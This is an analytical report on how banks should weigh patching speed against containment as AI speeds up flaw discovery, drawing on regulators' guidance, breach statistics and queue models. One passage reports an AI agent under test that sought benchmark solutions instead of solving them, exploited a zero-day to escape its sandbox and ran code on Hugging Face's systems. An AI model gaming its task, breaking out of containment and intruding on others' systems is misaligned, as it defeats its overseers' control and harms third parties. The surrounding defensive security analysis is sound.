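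Ioannidis, Pym and Williams model patching in large organisations as a trade-off between confidentiality and availability. A bank's customers notice an outage within minutes, but data theft may go undiscovered for months. Managers who are responsible for both may therefore give outages too much weight.

Containment makes a slow-to-patch core system safer by lowering the cost of a breach, but patch speed still matters. If barriers and tested recovery plans cut that cost from 100 units to 20, the best patching delay at an attack risk of 0.05 percent a day rises from zero to 16 days, which gives the bank time to test, and the expected cost falls from 0.50 to 0.26. If the attack risk rises to 0.25 percent a day, however, patching at once is again the best choice.

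### Two updates that failed

The Royal Bank of Scotland group's failure in June 2012 is a familiar warning about changing a core banking system. The damage came when staff removed a planned upgrade of the batch scheduler without having tested the removal itself. The incident did not involve an urgent security patch.

The failure hit at least 6.5 million UK customers, and the FCA found that it potentially affected 635 of the group's computer systems. Cash machines showed old balances, some customers abroad had no access to cash, and some companies could not pay wages. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of UK banks, fined the banks £14 million on top of the FCA's £42 million fine, according to the Bank of England's *PRA fines Royal Bank of Scotland, Natwest Bank and Ulster Bank* (2014).

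NatWest and Ulster Bank customers suffered most, partly because the two banks shared the failed scheduler. The Royal Bank of Scotland's own accounts had a separate one, and its customers had less trouble, although some of its updates needed information from the other two banks. The FCA also criticised the group for concentrating on recovering from incidents and giving too little attention to designing systems that could withstand them. In August 2010, almost two years before the incident, an internal audit had identified the risk of a scheduler failure.

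By March 2014 the group had set up four separate schedulers, so that one failure was less likely to affect several of its brands. RBS (2014) reported that the scheduler also ran twice as fast after the separation. This is a rare public example of segmentation inside a core. It probably protects better against accidents than against attacks. If the four schedulers are copies of the same product, they have the same flaws, and an intruder who can exploit one can try the same attack on the others.

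The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 is a better example of the danger of updating software quickly. The company's security software receives frequent automatic updates so it can recognise new kinds of attack. On 19 July a faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including machines at banks, airlines and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than 90 minutes, but someone had to repair many of the computers by hand before they could restart.

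That update did not fix a flaw, and it affected no mainframes. But customers all installed it at the same moment, so they could not warn each other, and Beattie and colleagues' model relies on such warnings for protection. A supplier can restore some of that protection by sending each update to a small group first, which might delay everyone else by hours rather than weeks.

Both failures suggest that a bank needs a tested way to undo a change, but neither shows that emergency security patches are especially dangerous. In the FCA's review of changes made in 2019, emergency changes caused fewer new incidents than major planned ones.

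### Protecting a system that has to wait

Security staff call measures that substitute for a missing patch "compensating controls". The simplest is to switch off the vulnerable service. Beattie and colleagues argue that an organisation that can do without the service probably should not be running it at all, or should run it where a break-in would do little harm. A bank might close an old mainframe connection that no current product uses. But most of the core has to keep running, so it needs other protection.

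**Segmentation** limits which machines can reach each other. A bank might let only its middleware contact the mainframe, and only with a fixed set of message types. An intruder on an employee's laptop would then have no direct route to the core. But the bank has to keep the routes it needs open, and an intruder who controls the middleware can use the same path as a customer's payment. Login directories and administrators' tools also reach across many segments.

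In July 2026, an AI agent escaped through such a necessary route. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, the benchmark of known flaws, in a restricted environment and without the usual safeguards. According to Crisanto and colleagues, the agent tried to obtain the solutions instead of working them out. It exploited a zero-day in an internal service for downloading software, gained higher access rights and reached the internet. It then used stolen logins and other flaws to run code on the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for AI models.

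Hugging Face reported that the intruder gained limited access to its internal data and credentials but did not change anything it offers the public. With the help of AI, the company noticed the break-in and worked through over 17,000 recorded events within hours, a job that would otherwise have taken days. The case is a serious warning against relying on a single barrier, but OpenAI had given the agent far more computing power and freedom than a typical criminal's AI tool would have.

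**Tighter access** means giving each person and program only the rights it needs, and asking people for a second proof of identity when they log in. These measures work well against stolen passwords, but do little against a flaw that lets an intruder skip the login check or against someone who takes over an account that needs broad rights.

**Filtering** rejects dangerous requests before they reach the vulnerable system. If a COBOL program mishandles a request for month 13, a filter can reject any month outside 1 to 12. The bank may be able to add that rule in hours, without changing the program.

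Before writing the filter, though, somebody has to know about the flaw and think of every way to trigger it. The filter misses data that arrives by another route, such as a nightly batch file. It also cannot detect an attack that looks like normal business, such as a fraudulent payment request to a program that should require a second approval but doesn't.

Backups let a bank restore records that an attacker has altered or destroyed, if the attacker could not reach the backups too. They cannot undo the theft of data or bring back money that has already left the bank. If an intruder has been changing balances for weeks, recent backups will contain the false figures, and the bank will have to find the last correct copy. Restoring the whole system can also bring back the flaw that the attacker exploited.

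A core is harder to restore than an ordinary file store because the bank must also replay every transaction made since the backup in the right order and match the results with other banks' records. Ulster Bank's recovery in 2012 took about three weeks, even though no attacker was involved. A bank that has never rehearsed a full restoration cannot know how long it would take.

**Manual fallback** means doing essential work by hand while the systems are down. A large bank can cover only a short list of urgent payments this way because it has too many transactions. RBS reported that its batch systems processed around 20 million transactions a day in 2014. A clerk who handled one a minute for eight hours would finish 480, so the same work would need more than 40,000 clerks. Even for urgent payments, staff would need a reliable record of customers' balances.

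These controls have different gaps, so a bank gains from using several together. But if the same administrator accounts manage the network barriers, the filters and the backups, an intruder who steals one of those accounts may be able to turn them all off. Temporary measures can also stay in place after they are no longer needed, like the "temporary" login arrangement from 2016 that Wilson described.

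Crisanto and colleagues also describe an attack on nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. A single attacker used commercial AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI to take more than 150 gigabytes of data. Gambit Security, which investigated the attack, concluded that standard measures, including segmentation and patching, could have dealt with many of the weaknesses. The case supports basic security in general, but it doesn't show whether segmentation or patching would have helped more.

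### What supervisors ask for

Supervisors have mostly asked banks to patch quickly at the edge of the network and contain attacks further in. The most detailed request comes from the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. In a letter of 7 July, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) told those banks' chief executives to submit an action plan by 31 October, setting out concrete measures, resources, responsibilities and deadlines.

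In the short term, Buch asks for faster patching at scale, better monitoring and supplier checks. Banks should begin with perimeter technologies and other systems exposed to the internet. They can then move to cloud and internal systems, paying particular attention to critical ones. This order fits the mainframe specialists' view that attackers are more likely to come through the systems around the core.

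Containment appears mainly among the longer-term measures. Buch advises banks to assume that attackers will get through the perimeter, possibly with zero-days. She recommends segmentation, continuous checks on users and programs, and regularly tested recovery. Banks should replace or update legacy technology, or protect it with comprehensive additional controls where replacement is not feasible. For many old cores, those controls are the realistic choice for now, because replacement takes years and can go badly wrong, as it did at the British bank TSB in 2018.

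A bank that followed this order strictly would speed up its changes before building the barriers that limit the harm from a missed flaw. Starting on both at once would be safer, even though segmentation takes longer to finish. The ECB plans to compare the action plans across banks, identify trends and weaknesses, and share its conclusions with the banks.

On the day of the letter, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, issued a warning about frontier models. Regulation Tomorrow reports that the board considers them a source of systemic risk. The board wants operators of important payment and settlement systems to review their security thoroughly, and supervisors to ensure those systems are adequately protected.

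In the UK, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which brings together financial firms and public authorities, published guidance in June. A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026) reports that firms may have to cut repair times from weeks to days, and sometimes to hours, while weighing the effect on their services. CMORG gives containment similar prominence. According to Financial Institutions News' *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026), CMORG wants firms to design for containment, isolate or remove legacy technology, and agree in advance on emergency routes for fixes. Firms that cannot patch immediately should apply compensating controls.

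The PRA, the FCA and the Bank of England added their own list of effective practices on 19 November. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch flaws* (2026) reports that they want firms to move from periodic patching to "exposure management", a continuous search for flaws, bad settings and other weaknesses. The regulators say firms should start with external systems and work inwards. They also say boards should seek assurance that controls will work during an incident, not only that they are well designed.

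The three authorities also encourage automatic patching where feasible, especially "hot patching", which changes a program without interrupting the service. Hot patching could remove one of the main reasons for delay. But a hot patch can still be faulty, and if many firms install it automatically at once, the result could resemble the CrowdStrike failure. A bank would be wise to begin with systems it can restore quickly, which seldom include the core.

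In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 64 percent of respondents said patching and handling flaws had gained the most management attention because of frontier AI. Managers focused on patching quickly may neglect recovery, but supervisors are testing recovery too. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank of England will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of how financial firms cope with disruption. The Bank is also preparing an exercise in which authorities must coordinate their response to several cyber incidents at once.

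In *Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, tells institutions to use segmentation and access restrictions to limit the damage when they cannot patch immediately.

American authorities have been less uniform. New York's financial regulator issued guidance on 21 May recommending that firms review their timelines for handling flaws and consider replacing legacy systems, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has stressed flexibility for banks to adopt AI in ways that suit their business. A presidential executive order set up a clearing house, Gold Eagle, to coordinate the discovery, checking and patching of flaws across critical infrastructure, including banks.

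SaltyCloud (2026), a compliance software vendor, describes a June directive from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that sets the strictest American deadline. Federal agencies must fix a flaw within three days if attackers are already exploiting it, can automate the attack, and can reach the system from the internet. The limit is two weeks for exploited flaws that attackers cannot automate. Agencies must begin applying these limits by 7 December 2026. Like the ECB, CISA distinguishes between systems by exposure, which matters because few agencies or banks connect their oldest systems directly to the internet.

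### Permission to go offline

If a supervisor treats every interruption as a failure, a bank that has to stop a service to patch it must choose between fixing the flaw and avoiding criticism. The Institute of International Finance, a global association of financial firms, wants supervisors to be more tolerant of interruptions. According to Crisanto and colleagues, it argues that frontier AI favours faster patching, even outside the usual maintenance windows. Supervisors and the public would then have to accept more planned downtime and see it as a sign of responsible security.

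AFME, which represents banks in Europe's wholesale markets, similarly asks ECB supervisors to let firms adjust their risk limits, including those on service downtime, so that they can patch. It also asks for fewer demanding inspections, which take up the time of the specialists who would fix the flaws. Buch's letter gives banks some relief of this kind by postponing an annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027.

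The industry has an obvious interest in looser rules, but its argument about downtime makes sense. Banks bundle patches into a few releases partly because each interruption has a cost. Suppose 20 patches a year each require the core to stop, and the bank installs them in *n* planned outages. Each outage costs 1 unit, and a breach again costs 100. Leaving aside faulty patches, and assuming that patches arrive evenly through the year:

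yearly cost = n + 20 × 100 × r × 365 / (2n)

If each open flaw carries a 0.01 percent daily risk of attack, the cost is lowest with about 6 planned outages a year. At 0.05 percent, the best number is 13 or 14. If customers and supervisors become more tolerant and the cost of an outage falls to a quarter of a unit, the best number at that higher risk doubles to about 27. A supervisor who wants cores patched faster can therefore help by making planned outages cheaper for the bank.

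This tolerance needs limits, because customers without access to their money suffer whether or not the bank planned the outage, and a bank could use security as an excuse for poor maintenance. Supervisors could reasonably require advance notice where possible, a maximum outage length and a tested way to reverse the change.

### Which demands bind

Most of these documents have little legal force of their own.

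| Document | Addressed to | Force |
|---|---|---|
| ECB letter, July 2026 | The largest euro-area banks | The ECB expects a plan; it lists specific measures "for consideration" |
| ESRB warning, July 2026 | Operators of important financial systems and their supervisors | Not binding |
| CMORG guidance, June 2026 | UK financial firms | Voluntary |
| UK authorities' AI practices, November 2026 | UK financial firms | Not binding |
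| New York guidance, May 2026 | Firms under the state regulator | Recommendations |
| CISA directive, June 2026 | US federal agencies | Binding on the agencies, not on banks |

The ECB's letter carries more weight than its wording suggests because it refers to the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that already binds banks. ECB supervisors will also discuss each plan with the bank and monitor its progress. But the letter sets no deadline for installing patches, so a bank can still argue that its core system needs longer to patch than its web servers.

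Guidance without legal force can also matter after something has gone wrong. The FCA fined the Royal Bank of Scotland group under a general rule that firms must take reasonable care to control their affairs and have adequate systems for managing risk. Alston & Bird expects the standard of "reasonable security" to keep rising as the threat from AI grows. A bank may therefore find it hard to defend a late patch if it ignored the new advice, but it could also face a penalty under the same kind of rule if it rushes a patch to its core without a tested way to reverse it.

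## How fast banks patch and how fast flaws are exploited

According to published figures, organisations typically need weeks to fix a known flaw. Among the small minority of flaws that attackers have used, exploitation now begins, on average, before a patch exists. These figures mostly describe ordinary servers and network devices, so they are good evidence about the systems in front of a bank's core but weak evidence about the core itself.

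### Verizon's breach data

The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* from Verizon, the US telecoms company, covers more than 31,000 security incidents in 145 countries between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025. More than 22,000 of them were confirmed breaches, in which an unauthorised party obtained data. Almost a hundred contributors supplied the cases, including forensic firms, law enforcement agencies and insurance brokers. The period ended five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the data show how organisations coped before models of that class existed.

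In Verizon's data, attackers began 31 percent of breaches by exploiting a flaw, up from 20 percent a year earlier, which made exploitation the most common way in. The 31 percent figure excludes breaches caused by accidents or by insiders misusing their access. The share that began with stolen credentials fell from 22 to 13 percent, partly because Verizon started counting pretexting, in which a criminal deceives someone with an invented story, as a separate way in. Without that change, the share would have been 16 percent. Attackers used stolen credentials at some stage in 39 percent of breaches.

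Part of the rise to 31 percent may come from how Verizon gathered its cases. This year it collected more of them in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns, which often use one flaw against many victims. In one campaign, a ransomware gang used a single zero-day in Oracle's E-Business Suite, a package of business software, to attack more than 100 organisations.

Verizon's chapter on finance and insurance counts 1,300 breaches. Attackers started 22 percent of them by exploiting a flaw, 20 percent by phishing and 15 percent with stolen credentials. American Banker's *Unpatched software is now the top way into banks* (2026) takes its headline from these numbers, but the two-point lead is too small to support it, because the margin of error on that gap would be about 3.5 points in a random sample of this size. The figures also include insurers. Verizon could identify only 50 breaches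 as involving large organisations and did not know the victim's size in 892 cases, so the sample may contain few of the big banks that run their own mainframes.

American Banker also describes a breach in which attackers stole bank customers' data without needing to access a core banking system. They exploited an unpatched flaw in a firewall at Marquis Software Solutions, which provides marketing and compliance services to financial institutions, so those institutions could not have prevented the theft by patching their own systems. The attackers took data on roughly 824,000 customers of 80 banks and credit unions, including Social Security numbers and account information.

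### How long known flaws stay open

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a public list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Verizon combined scans from more than 13,000 organisations to see how many of the listed flaws each had fixed. In 2025 the organisations fully fixed 26 percent, down from 38 percent the year before. They did nothing about 16 percent and fixed the remaining 58 percent on some machines but not others. A flaw that a company patches on 990 of its 1,000 servers counts as only partly fixed, so the 26 percent is not the share of vulnerable machines repaired.

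The median time from detecting a flaw to completely fixing it rose from 32 to 43 days. Even 43 days may be too low, because a median of completion times leaves out flaws that companies are still fixing, including some of the slowest cases. Security Decision Science's *Survival Analysis* warns that dropping unfinished cases makes everything look faster.

Verizon also used a method that avoids this problem. The security company Qualys supplied more than a billion records, each covering one flaw on one machine, and the researchers calculated the share still unfixed week by week. Abbasi (2026), writing for Qualys, describes the results in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. In 2025, 35 percent of the flaws recorded were still unfixed after 28 days, compared with 27 percent in 2024, and about 9 percent looked likely to stay unfixed indefinitely. In all four years of data, organisations fixed only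 30 to 40 percent in the first week.

Abbasi gives a median of nine days from detection to repair, much shorter than the 43 days, probably because the nine days apply to one machine and the 43 days run until a company has fixed all of its machines. A bank could patch its typical server in nine days and still have one server open to attack for six weeks.

Organisations have far more patching to do than they did in 2022. The Qualys data contained 68.7 million cases of a listed flaw on a machine that year and 527.3 million in 2025, although the number of organisations changed little. The number still open after 28 days rose from 31 million to 184 million, but fell from 45 to 35 percent of the total. Organisations patched more slowly in 2025 than in 2024, but faster than in 2022. Abbasi concludes that only automated repair can close the gap. Qualys sells automated repair, so it has a commercial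 interest in that conclusion, but the growth in volume is real whether or not automation is the right remedy.

Edgescan, a security company, reports similar times of roughly 48 to 76 days to fix serious flaws in web applications, according to *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026), a page on a personal website. Cyentia, which analyses security data, doubts all such averages because publishers seldom explain how they calculated them. Verizon's report gives no patch times for finance, so a bank cannot use it to tell whether 43 days is fast or slow for the sector.

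### Two measures of time to exploit

Mandiant, Google's incident response business, measures time to exploit from the day a patch comes out to the first observed attack (xm4ch1ne), so a negative number means the attack came before the patch. The average was 63 days in 2018 and minus 1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *Google Mandiant* (Breaker Rolfe, 2024) reports a fall from 32 days to five in 2023. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates minus 7 days for 2025.

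Zero Day Clock, a public website, measures the time from the day a flaw's record appears in the US National Vulnerability Database to the earliest accepted sign of exploitation. Under its *Methodology*, the site groups flaws by the year in their CVE number and reports a median and an average that leaves out the most extreme 10 percent of cases.

| Year | Mandiant average (days) | Zero Day Clock average (days) | Zero Day Clock median (days) |
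|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 63 | 830 | 771 |
| 2023 | 5 | 127 | 5.3 |
| 2024 | −1 | 53 | 0.5 |
| 2025 | −7 (estimate) | 21 | 0 |
| 2026, to May | not available | 2.4 | 0 |

Both measures fall steeply, but they disagree so much about 2018 that they cannot be measuring the same thing.

Patching can protect a bank even when the average time from patch to exploitation is negative. Suppose attackers exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch comes out and another 46 days after. The average is minus 7 days, but a bank that installs patches within six weeks is safe from the second flaw. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* also combines flaws that patching could stop with flaws it usually couldn't. It reports that organisations fixed 88 percent of 52 high-profile flaws more slowly than attackers exploited them. But attackers were already exploiting half of the 52 before disclosure, when there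 was usually no patch to install. Organisations were too slow on about 20 of the other 26, a poor record that faster patching could improve.

The most useful figures for planning exclude zero-days. StackHawk (2026), a security software company, cites Google's finding that, of the flaws attackers first exploited after disclosure, 12 percent were exploited within a day of the patch, 29 percent within a week and 56 percent within a month. If the same shares hold for a bank's web servers, patching within a week would come before the first attack for about 71 percent of such flaws, while patching after a month would do so for only 44 percent. The bank would often have somewhat longer, because the first attack anywhere is unlikely to be on that bank.

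In their BIS paper, Crisanto and colleagues make the more dramatic claim that the window between discovery and exploitation has narrowed "from weeks to minutes". They give no data for this, and their footnote cites only the Institute of International Finance's recommendation to patch faster. In their conclusion, they write that the same interval may be measured in hours. A bank should not base its patching deadlines on the "minutes" claim.

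### Why the exploit times look so short

Mandiant and Zero Day Clock count only flaws that attackers have exploited, so a median of zero days applies only to those flaws. Zero Day Clock estimates that they are about 1.5 percent of all published flaws, and Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* gives a rate of 0.8 percent for 2025. By Zero Day Clock's figures for 2025, attackers had exploited 54 percent of the 1.5 percent by the day of disclosure, or about 0.8 percent of all published flaws. A bank often cannot tell in advance which flaws attackers will exploit.

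Recent flaws have also had less time to be exploited. The 2026 figures in the table cover only 44 flaws and date from 11 May, so none of those flaws could have an exploit time of more than about 130 days, while a flaw from 2018 has had eight years to be exploited. Suppose attackers exploit 100 flaws from every year, 50 within a week of disclosure and 50 after more than a year. Each spring, the current year's data will contain only the quick exploits, so the average will be a few days even though attackers have not become faster.

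Tom's Hardware reported that no flaws from 2026 stayed unexploited beyond six weeks, compared with about 24 percent for the year before. This comparison is misleading because the 2026 figure leaves out slower cases, which attackers had not exploited yet. A fairer comparison would count only exploits that appeared within, say, 90 days of disclosure in every year.

The early figures are probably too high. Zero Day Clock often treats the date a flaw was added to a list of exploited flaws as the date it was first exploited, and CISA's list began only in November 2021. If attackers exploited a flaw within a week in July 2018 but the project had no earlier record of the attack, it would calculate an exploit time of more than 1,200 days. The project reduces this error by taking dates from a collection of published exploits, but it may still help explain why the project's 2018 average is 13 times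 Mandiant's.

The definitions are also inconsistent. jericho (2026), who works on the commercial flaw database VulnDB, points out in the blog post *Zero Day Clock* that the project stops its clock at confirmed exploitation on one page and at the release of an exploit on another. The two can be months apart, because researchers often publish exploits that no criminal has used. The starting date is also unreliable, because a CVE record does not show when a flaw first became public. If a flaw becomes public in January, attackers use it in February and its CVE record appears in March, the project will count it as a zero-day even though it had been public for weeks before the attacks.

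Zero-day counts depend heavily on the counting method. According to jericho, Zero Day Clock counted 320 for 2024 and VulnDB only 89. Although jericho has a professional interest in VulnDB, Google's count is close to VulnDB's. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a roughly steady number of exploited zero-days, with 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Zero Day Clock's count is higher partly because it also includes flaws that attackers first exploited on the day of disclosure.

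Attackers are probably getting faster, though by less than the headlines suggest. Rapid7 found that the median time before a flaw joined CISA's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 to 5 days. It also counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that were confirmed as exploited in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. AI is not the main explanation for the fall up to 2025, since Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not see that year's breaches as a direct result of AI. The ExploitGym tests, in which Mythos Preview built some exploits within two hours, are a better guide to what has changed since.

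Attackers also still use many old flaws. Verizon examined 991 flaws on CISA's list that attackers had used in the previous 12 months. Nearly half were attacked almost every day, and only 20 percent of those had CVE numbers from 2024 or 2025. Organisations had had about two years to patch the rest. A bank with a long backlog could therefore prevent many attacks by patching old flaws, even if it can't patch new ones before attackers exploit them. If it has to prioritise, it could start with the flaws attacked most recently, because the chance that attackers return to a flaw falls by about half after 30 days without attacks and by half again after 90. Verizon warns that AI could change this pattern by making it easier to keep many exploits in use at once.

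### How a fix reaches the mainframe

Fixes for z/OS are handled differently from those for ordinary servers. IBM records each fault in a document called an APAR and issues the repair as a PTF, a small package of replacement code. When the repair is ready, IBM closes the APAR and, if the fault affects security, lists it with its severity score on the portal for vetted customers. IBM does not update the portal at weekends or on US holidays unless there is a global threat.

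The bank's system programmers can set the fixes to download automatically. They then run SMP/E, the program that installs and tracks z/OS software, to compare IBM's list with what is on the bank's machines and report the missing fixes. IBM later puts the same fixes into a bundle of recommended service. A bank that reads the portal can install an urgent fix before the bundle comes out. Otherwise, it has to wait for the bundle and then for its own next maintenance window.

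Before that window, the bank tests the fixes on a copy of the system, because a faulty fix could stop the core. If IBM later marks an installed security fix as faulty, the bank must either remove it, which reopens the flaw, or keep it and accept the error until a corrected version arrives. IBM also tells customers to install fixes for z/OS functions they do not use, since an attacker can exploit any code on the machine.

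How often banks install these fixes is harder to establish. One question in IBM's FAQ begins "I do service every quarter", which suggests that IBM's customers are familiar with a quarterly routine but doesn't show how common it is. The FCA's review, which found monthly to quarterly changes to core systems, is better evidence, but it covered all kinds of change in 2019, so it gives only a rough idea of how often banks patch z/OS today.

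### Quarterly and monthly patching compared

Suppose a bank installs mainframe fixes once a quarter and needs 20 days to test them. A fix waits 45 days on average for the next installation date, so the total is 65 days. Another bank installs fixes every month and tests for 10 days, which gives an average of 15 + 10 = 25 days. An IBM executive has given two figures for the time attackers need to produce an exploit, 23 days and nine hours. Subtracting each of these from the banks' averages gives the exposure:

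| Schedule | Average time to install | Exposed if exploit takes 23 days | Exposed if exploit takes nine hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, 20 days' testing | 65 days | 42 days | 64.6 days |
| Monthly, 10 days' testing | 25 days | 2 days | 24.6 days |

The 2-day figure understates the exposure because it is an average in which early fixes offset late ones. With monthly installation, a fix may go in anywhere from day 10 to day 40, depending on when it arrives. A bank that installs a fix on day 12 is 11 days ahead of the exploit, but that lead doesn't protect it from a different flaw that it fixes on day 38. If early fixes count as zero exposure rather than negative exposure, the average is nearly 5 days. The other three figures hardly change.

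Moving from the quarterly to the monthly schedule cuts exposure by about 37 days if exploits take 23 days to appear and 40 days if they take nine hours. Faster patching therefore still helps when exploits appear sooner, although no regular schedule can then eliminate the exposure. Even a bank that installed an urgent fix as an emergency change within three days would be exposed for 2.6 days if an exploit appeared in nine hours, and would need other protection for that time.

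The example assumes that attackers start working the day IBM releases the fix, although IBM's secrecy may delay them. A bank should not treat either exploit time as a measurement for z/OS.

### What banks reported after testing Mythos

Wall Street banks that tested Mythos Preview in 2026 said that fixes that used to take weeks now took days. For the quarterly bank in the example, patching in five days instead of 65 would cut the exposure after a nine-hour exploit from 64.6 days to 4.6.

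The claim is plausible for web servers and middleware, because a bank can usually update one machine while others carry the traffic. It is less plausible for a whole core, which the banks may not have included when they tested the model. A statement about "days" also means little unless the bank says when it starts and stops counting. Organisations already had a median of nine days in 2025 by the measure Abbasi uses, and 43 days by Verizon's main measure.

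CMORG described the same change in its June guidance, but as a forecast. Crisanto and colleagues found that some large financial institutions see frontier AI as a possible threat to the whole system, while others think their existing risk management can handle it.

Banks could make such claims much easier to judge by publishing the share of flaws still open after 7 and 28 days, with separate figures for core banking software and for everything else. An attacker could not learn from these figures which flaws were open.

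### Why the figures leave out the core

Verizon's patching study covers only flaws with CVE numbers, and Zero Day Clock's exploitation data start from the public database of CVE records. Their averages therefore leave out most flaws in z/OS and in banks' own COBOL, even if attackers exploit them. The main exceptions are well-known flaws in shared components, such as the Log4j logging library, for which IBM may give CVE numbers in its notices.

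SecurityWeek reports that the three flaws Mandiant most often saw attackers use to get in were in SAP NetWeaver, Oracle's E-Business Suite and Microsoft SharePoint, all ordinary business software. Kutscher adds that espionage groups target routers and the devices that staff use to connect from outside. Large banks have many systems of these kinds around their cores. The case for patching them faster is strong, because the patches are public, attackers often need only days to exploit a flaw, and most organisations take weeks to patch it.

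Monthly or quarterly installation of z/OS fixes implies an average delay of several weeks, but there is no comparable figure for how long an attacker needs to turn an IBM fix into an exploit. Without that figure, a bank can't estimate its full exposure window. A bank that installs monthly and keeps tests short would be nearly fast enough if attackers needed a month, but would have to rely on emergency changes and containment if they needed nine hours. The bank can still measure its own delay exactly, from the day IBM closed each record to the day the fix went into production.

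## Whether fixing can keep up with finding

Even a bank that tests quickly and releases often will fall behind if flaws are found faster than its staff can repair them. In open-source software, AI has so far sped up finding flaws far more than fixing them. Whether the backlog eventually clears depends on how many flaws the code contains, how many new ones programmers add, and how many the staff can repair in a month.

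### A model of the backlog

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, treats repair as a queue. Each system has a pool of *U* hidden flaws. People and tools find a share *s* of them each month, and AI multiplies that share by a factor *k*. Some findings are false alarms or too minor to matter, so only a fraction θ needs repair. Those flaws join a backlog, from which staff can clear at most μ a month. In slightly simplified notation:

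flaws needing repair each month = θ × k × s × U

The backlog is stable while this number stays below μ. Setting the two equal gives the critical acceleration factor, the largest increase in search speed that the repair staff can absorb:

critical k = μ / (θ × s × U)

Suppose a bank's software contains 1,000 hidden flaws. Without AI, the bank finds 1 percent of them a month, and half of those need repair, which makes five repairs a month. Its staff can make 20, so the critical factor is 20 / 5 = 4.

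If AI makes the search ten times as fast, the bank at first finds 50 flaws a month that need repair, 30 more than its staff can handle. But each flaw found leaves fewer to find. If no new flaws enter the code, the backlog peaks at about 117 after about nine months and clears after about 22. By then the bank has found 89 percent of the original flaws, which would have taken more than 18 years at the old speed.

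If programmers add 50 new flaws a month, however, the pool shrinks only to 500, because at that size the bank finds flaws as fast as programmers add them. Half of the flaws found need repair, which is 25 a month, and the staff can repair only 20, so the backlog never clears. Searching more slowly would only postpone the problem, since at any constant search speed the number of flaws needing repair eventually settles at 25 a month. To clear the backlog, the bank has to repair more flaws or add fewer.

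| New flaws a month | Repairs a month | Peak backlog | Backlog clears after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 117 | 22 months |
| 0 | 40 | 11 | 5 months |
| 50 | 20 | No peak | Never |
| 50 | 40 | 23 | 11 months |

A core that the bank rarely changes may resemble the rows with no new flaws, while the apps, web services and middleware around it, which change constantly, may resemble the rows with 50. An old core is therefore worth searching thoroughly, because the work can be finished. But finishing may take years if few people can safely change the code. At five repairs a month, they would need more than eight years to fix the 500 flaws that need repair, however fast AI found them.

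An important weakness of Faghani's model is that a flaw creates no danger until it has been found and added to the backlog, so a bank that never searched would appear perfectly safe. In reality, an attacker may find a flaw before the bank does. A bank that knows about a flaw but can't yet fix it can at least filter requests or restrict access, provided it keeps its list of open flaws secret.

### Faster repair against segmentation

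Faghani also simulated how backlogs help an attack spread through 260 connected systems over 70 time steps. All the parameters are fictional. A system with more open flaws is more likely to catch an infection from a compromised neighbour:

susceptibility = 1 − e^(−0.55 × backlog)

Susceptibility is 42 percent for a system with one open flaw and 94 percent for a system with five. Cutting a system's backlog from 20 flaws to 10 therefore barely affects the spread, but cutting it from two to zero affects it greatly.

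Faghani then compared two defences in a network where a few hubs have very many connections and AI makes discovery eight times as fast. One defence doubled repair capacity, and the other used segmentation to weaken every connection by 60 percent. Risk here means the share of the network that attackers control at the end, weighted by each system's importance.

| Result | Doubled repair | Segmentation | Both |
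|---|---|---|---|
| Average backlog | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| Risk | 0.657 | 0.828 | 0.623 |
| Time steps until attackers control 20 percent | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

In the paper's results, doubled repair led to a much lower risk than segmentation, and the margins of error, about 0.01, are too small to explain the gap. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract and discussion that segmentation can reduce the spread more effectively than faster repair alone in networks of this kind. Adding segmentation to doubled repair lowered the risk only from 0.657 to 0.623.

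The model's equations suggest that repair did better because it makes each system harder to attack directly as well as slowing the spread between systems. At the average backlogs in the table, susceptibility is about 17 percent with doubled repair and 38 percent without it. Segmentation reduces the effect of that 38 percent on spread by three fifths, to about 15 percent, so the two defences slow the spread by similar amounts. The simulation also leaves out the benefit of the extra time segmentation gives the security team, because compromised systems never recover in its formula.

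This paper does not support the claim that segmentation works better than faster repair. It also doesn't show that faster repair works better for a real bank, because Faghani did not calibrate the parameters or compare the costs of the two defences. Segmenting a network may be expensive, but a bank with only a few experienced COBOL programmers may be unable to double its repair capacity at any price.

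### Flaws found and fixed in Project Glasswing

The best public figures on finding and fixing flaws come from Anthropic's scans of open-source software. They do not cover the private code of its Glasswing partners. The May figures below come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a mailing-list post that quotes the company's public count. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

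| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, maintainers had patched about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them. The April figure of over 99 percent unpatched is out of date, but the backlog has grown since then. Between April and November, maintainers received reports of about 650 flaws a month and patched about 100. In Faghani's terms, there were more than six times as many arrivals as repairs.

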